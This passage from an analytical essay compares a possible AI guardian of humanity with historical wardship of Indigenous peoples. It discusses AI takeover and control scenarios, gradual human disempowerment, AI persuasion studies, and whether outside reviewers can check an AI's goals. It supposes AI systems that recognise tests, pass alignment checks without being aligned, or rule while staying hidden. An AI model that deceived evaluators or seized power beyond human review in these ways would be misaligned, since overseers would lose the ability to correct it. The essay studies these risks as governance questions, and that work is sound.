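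People whose labour nobody needs are also in a weak position. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments educated their citizens and gave them political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Norway is an oil-rich democracy, but it was already democratic when it found the oil. American settlers mostly wanted the tribes' land and had little use for their labour, and Congress had the tribes removed. The Villas-Bôas brothers didn't need the labour of the Xingu's peoples either, but they cared about those peoples and didn't want their land.

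An AI that needs nothing from humans would have less reason to exploit us than past guardians did, but also less reason to keep us. How we fared would depend on whether it wanted the same resources as we do, and whether it cared enough to leave us some.

### Writing the terms in advance

No isolated people designed its guardian. The Tasmanian exiles, for example, had no say in George Augustus Robinson's character. Humans might design theirs. In an essay that compares AI to a second intelligent species, Carlsmith notes that "we get to build the aliens in question". The builders could give an AI a narrow task, an end date and no wish to hold on to power.

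This is the most hopeful difference, but the terms have to survive the change in power that follows. Congress was able to break the treaty Lone Wolf relied on, whereas the Cherokees' 1866 treaty held because a court enforced it. The builders would also be a few companies or governments, so most people would have no more say in the terms than the Tasmanians had in Robinson's instructions.

They would also need to know that the AI had taken on the goals they intended. Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among Alaskan grizzlies until one killed him. A man who cleaned up the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith thinks AI presents the opposite problem, because developers train it to seem human and it may have reasons to seem more human than it is.

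Current attempts show how hard it is to check an AI's goals from outside. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. The report also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own AI, evaluates the risk assessment.

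Three evaluators at METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An AI guardian would be that capable by definition, so their main reason for thinking the risk was low would not apply to it.

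METR later got much more access, to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR kept the right to tell readers about the redactions. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

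For now, people can write an AI's terms but can't reliably confirm that it has accepted them, partly because the science is young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests is well aligned or has only learned to pass them. Better methods may come, and outside reviewers already have more independence than petitioners to the League of Nations had.

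### Who would take humanity's side?

Outsiders, including newspaper readers, Aboriginal legal services and an international court, sometimes helped wards whom governments had failed. Some people within the guardian governments also dissented, such as the prosecutor Figueiredo.

If an AI ruled everyone, people would have no outside power to appeal to. Another AI might come closest, but most proposed guardians would prevent anyone from building one. If the AI worked through thousands of copies of itself, perhaps none of them would expose abuses as Figueiredo did. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even dictators need human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and that machines could take over those jobs.

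This difference puts humanity in a worse position than most wards. It matters less while several governments and companies control AI systems of similar strength, because each can still expose or restrain the others.

### Would we know, and could we still say no?

The people of an isolated valley may never learn that officials are keeping doctors away. Humans living under an AI Nanny would know about it, so they could complain, organise and look for mistakes. Like the captives in Tegmark's zoo, they might also be unhappier than people who had never heard of their guardian.

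People who knew that an AI guardian had set a limit still wouldn't know what lay beyond it, so their agreement would be uninformed in much the same way as an isolated people's refusal of contact. A hidden guardian would leave them even worse off, because they couldn't object to decisions they didn't know had been made.

Consent also means less if the guardian is very good at obtaining it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics, done paid research and competed for cash prizes. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to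 Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and an AI raised it by 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were also bad at spotting falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (r = 0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

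When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about lasting beliefs, but a vote depends only on what people think that day. If the guardian of the eastern valley could talk to every voter on the morning of the yearly vote, it might keep winning regardless of its record. An AI that ran people's homes could also repeat the conversation daily, and these experiments did not test daily repetition.

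One safeguard the results suggest is to let an AI guardian argue only at human speed during a vote on its own future, and to give its opponents equal time. This would remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but it might not be enough against a superintelligence with better arguments, some of which could be true.

### Losing influence without a guardian

Humanity could also end up like a ward without any AI taking charge. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. AI could remove the need for human work and thought, and then weaken people's ability to steer.

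Humans could lose power to AI without anyone intending it. Firms would replace workers with AI to avoid losing to competitors that did. People would lose wages and then much of their power as customers, whose spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. A government could tax the AI companies and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Politicians might keep holding elections while relying on AI to write and explain the laws.

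Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity under AI with Indigenous peoples in North America. In some ways their cultures are livelier than ever, because artists have new tools and distant communities can keep in touch. But they are marginal within states that other people run. Human culture could likewise flourish in a world whose direction humans no longer set.

The closest parallel in the history of wardship may be the loss of Indigenous land under the Dawes Act. Congress chose that policy, but much of the later loss happened one plot at a time. Someone looking only for an official who had taken the land would have missed many of these losses.

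How likely this is depends on large assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. People might also notice this loss and pass laws that reserve some decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence those laws, and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

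Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, thinks people could slowly lose the ability to choose for themselves even if AI acted in everyone's best interests. They would let it choose their jobs, meals and partners because it chose better, and anyone who insisted on deciding for themselves would get worse results. Humanity would end up under something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who can't.

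Krook holds that no reward could make up for this loss, and compares people who accepted it to the "happy slaves" American slaveholders often described. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His answer gives us good reason to distrust a guardian's reports about how content its wards are. It doesn't show that someone who gladly lets an AI plan her meals is a slave, since she can stop whenever she likes. The danger is that she may later be unable to stop, because she has forgotten how to cook or nobody sells ingredients any more.

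### Six conditions for a guardian

The harms of wardship suggest six conditions that any guardian of humanity should meet:

1. **No competing interest.** The guardian gains nothing from its wards' losses, unlike the settlers who supported the Dawes Act.
2. **Outside review.** Someone who doesn't answer to the guardian can inspect its work and overrule it. Nobody could do this at Brazil's posts before 1967.
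3. **A voice.** The wards can complain, and the guardian has to respond. The Flinders Island exiles had to write to Queen Victoria.
4. **A way out.** The wards can end the arrangement themselves, as American tribes can when they take over a federal clinic.
5. **An end date.** The guardian's power lapses unless the wards renew it, so the guardian doesn't get to decide when they are ready.
6. **Reversibility.** If the arrangement turns out to be a mistake, people can get back what it took from them.

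Meeting all six conditions would not guarantee a good result, and the Xingu park did well while meeting few of them. The brothers who ran it did not answer to its residents, who could not vote them out. But the residents were lucky in their guardians, and the conditions are meant for people who can't count on such luck. The conditions would also do little against gradual disempowerment, which has no guardian to review or dismiss.

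The table applies the conditions to Goertzel's AI Nanny, Tegmark's protector god, and a narrow ban on building a rival superintelligence. The table assumes that elected governments enforce the ban by treaty, using AI they can inspect and switch off.

| Condition | AI Nanny | Narrow ban | Protector god |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competing interest | Fails: it has to stay in power | Partly meets it: governments may favour their own laboratories | Partly meets it: it seeks people's happiness, but also needs to stay hidden |
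| Outside review | Fails: it judges complaints itself | Can meet it, through courts and inspectors | Fails |
| A voice | Partly meets it: it takes suggestions and predicts objections | Partly meets it: voters have a voice, but people in other countries may not | Fails |
| A way out | Fails | Can meet it, if governments can repeal the ban | Fails |
| An end date | Partly meets it: it steps down within 200 years, but for a cleverer AI | Can meet it, if the treaty lapses unless governments renew it | Fails |
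| Reversibility | Fails: nobody could fix a serious flaw once it was running | Mostly meets it: people can build later, but those who died waiting for a cure stay dead | Fails: it lets some children die to keep its secret |

The narrow ban does best largely because humans would run it. If the gatekeeper AI enforced the same ban permanently, people would have no outside review, no way out and no end date. A treaty could also meet the conditions on paper but fail them in practice, as Ecuador's rules for isolated peoples did. Its inspectors would need access to information that governments and companies could not redact.

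The protector god does worst, although many people might prefer to live under it. If it made a mistake, they could not know there was anything to correct.

### Could the danger of extinction excuse a worse guardian?

Someone who expects AI or an engineered plague to kill everyone may consider these conditions dispensable. A guardian that nobody can dismiss is better than extinction, and people living under one might still regain their freedom.

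This reply has force, but it depends on how dangerous the guardian would be. Suppose humanity has a 15 per cent chance of extinction if it goes on governing itself, which is the middle of Hinton's range for AI, and a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad under a guardian. If extinction is worth 0, a free future 1, and life under a working guardian *v*, then the guardian is the better choice when 0.95*v* is greater than 0.85, which means *v* is above about 0.89. The guardian would be the worse choice if life under it lost more than about a tenth of the value of a free future.

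If building and running the guardian also carried a 15 per cent risk, *v* would have to be more than 1, so life under the guardian would have to be better than freedom. METR's reviews suggest that nobody can yet say which of these risk figures is more accurate for a system that powerful.

There are also options besides a guardian and no protection. If a narrow ban reduced the risk from 15 per cent to 8 per cent and left people free in other ways, *v* would need to be about 0.97 for the guardian to be worth choosing. A defender of the guardian must show that it would do better than such a ban, as well as better than no protection.

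Even a grave danger would not excuse failing every condition. It might justify stopping a single country from leaving the ban whenever it liked, because one laboratory could endanger everyone. It might also justify keeping the recipe for a plague secret, though judges could still review that decision in private. Refusing to hear complaints, however, would probably not make extinction less likely. An end date matters most when the danger is real, because guardians tend to stay after the emergency has passed. The Tasmanian exiles had been in real danger from settlers, but the government kept them on Flinders Island long after the war ended.

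The best argument for accepting a worse guardian is that human enforcement lapses. Governments that promised to protect isolated peoples closed guard posts when money ran short, and a ban on superintelligence would have to last through many elections and budget cuts. Brazil reopened its base on the upper Envira after the Txapanawa came out of the forest, but if a lapse in the ban let someone build a hostile superintelligence, humanity might not survive to restore it.
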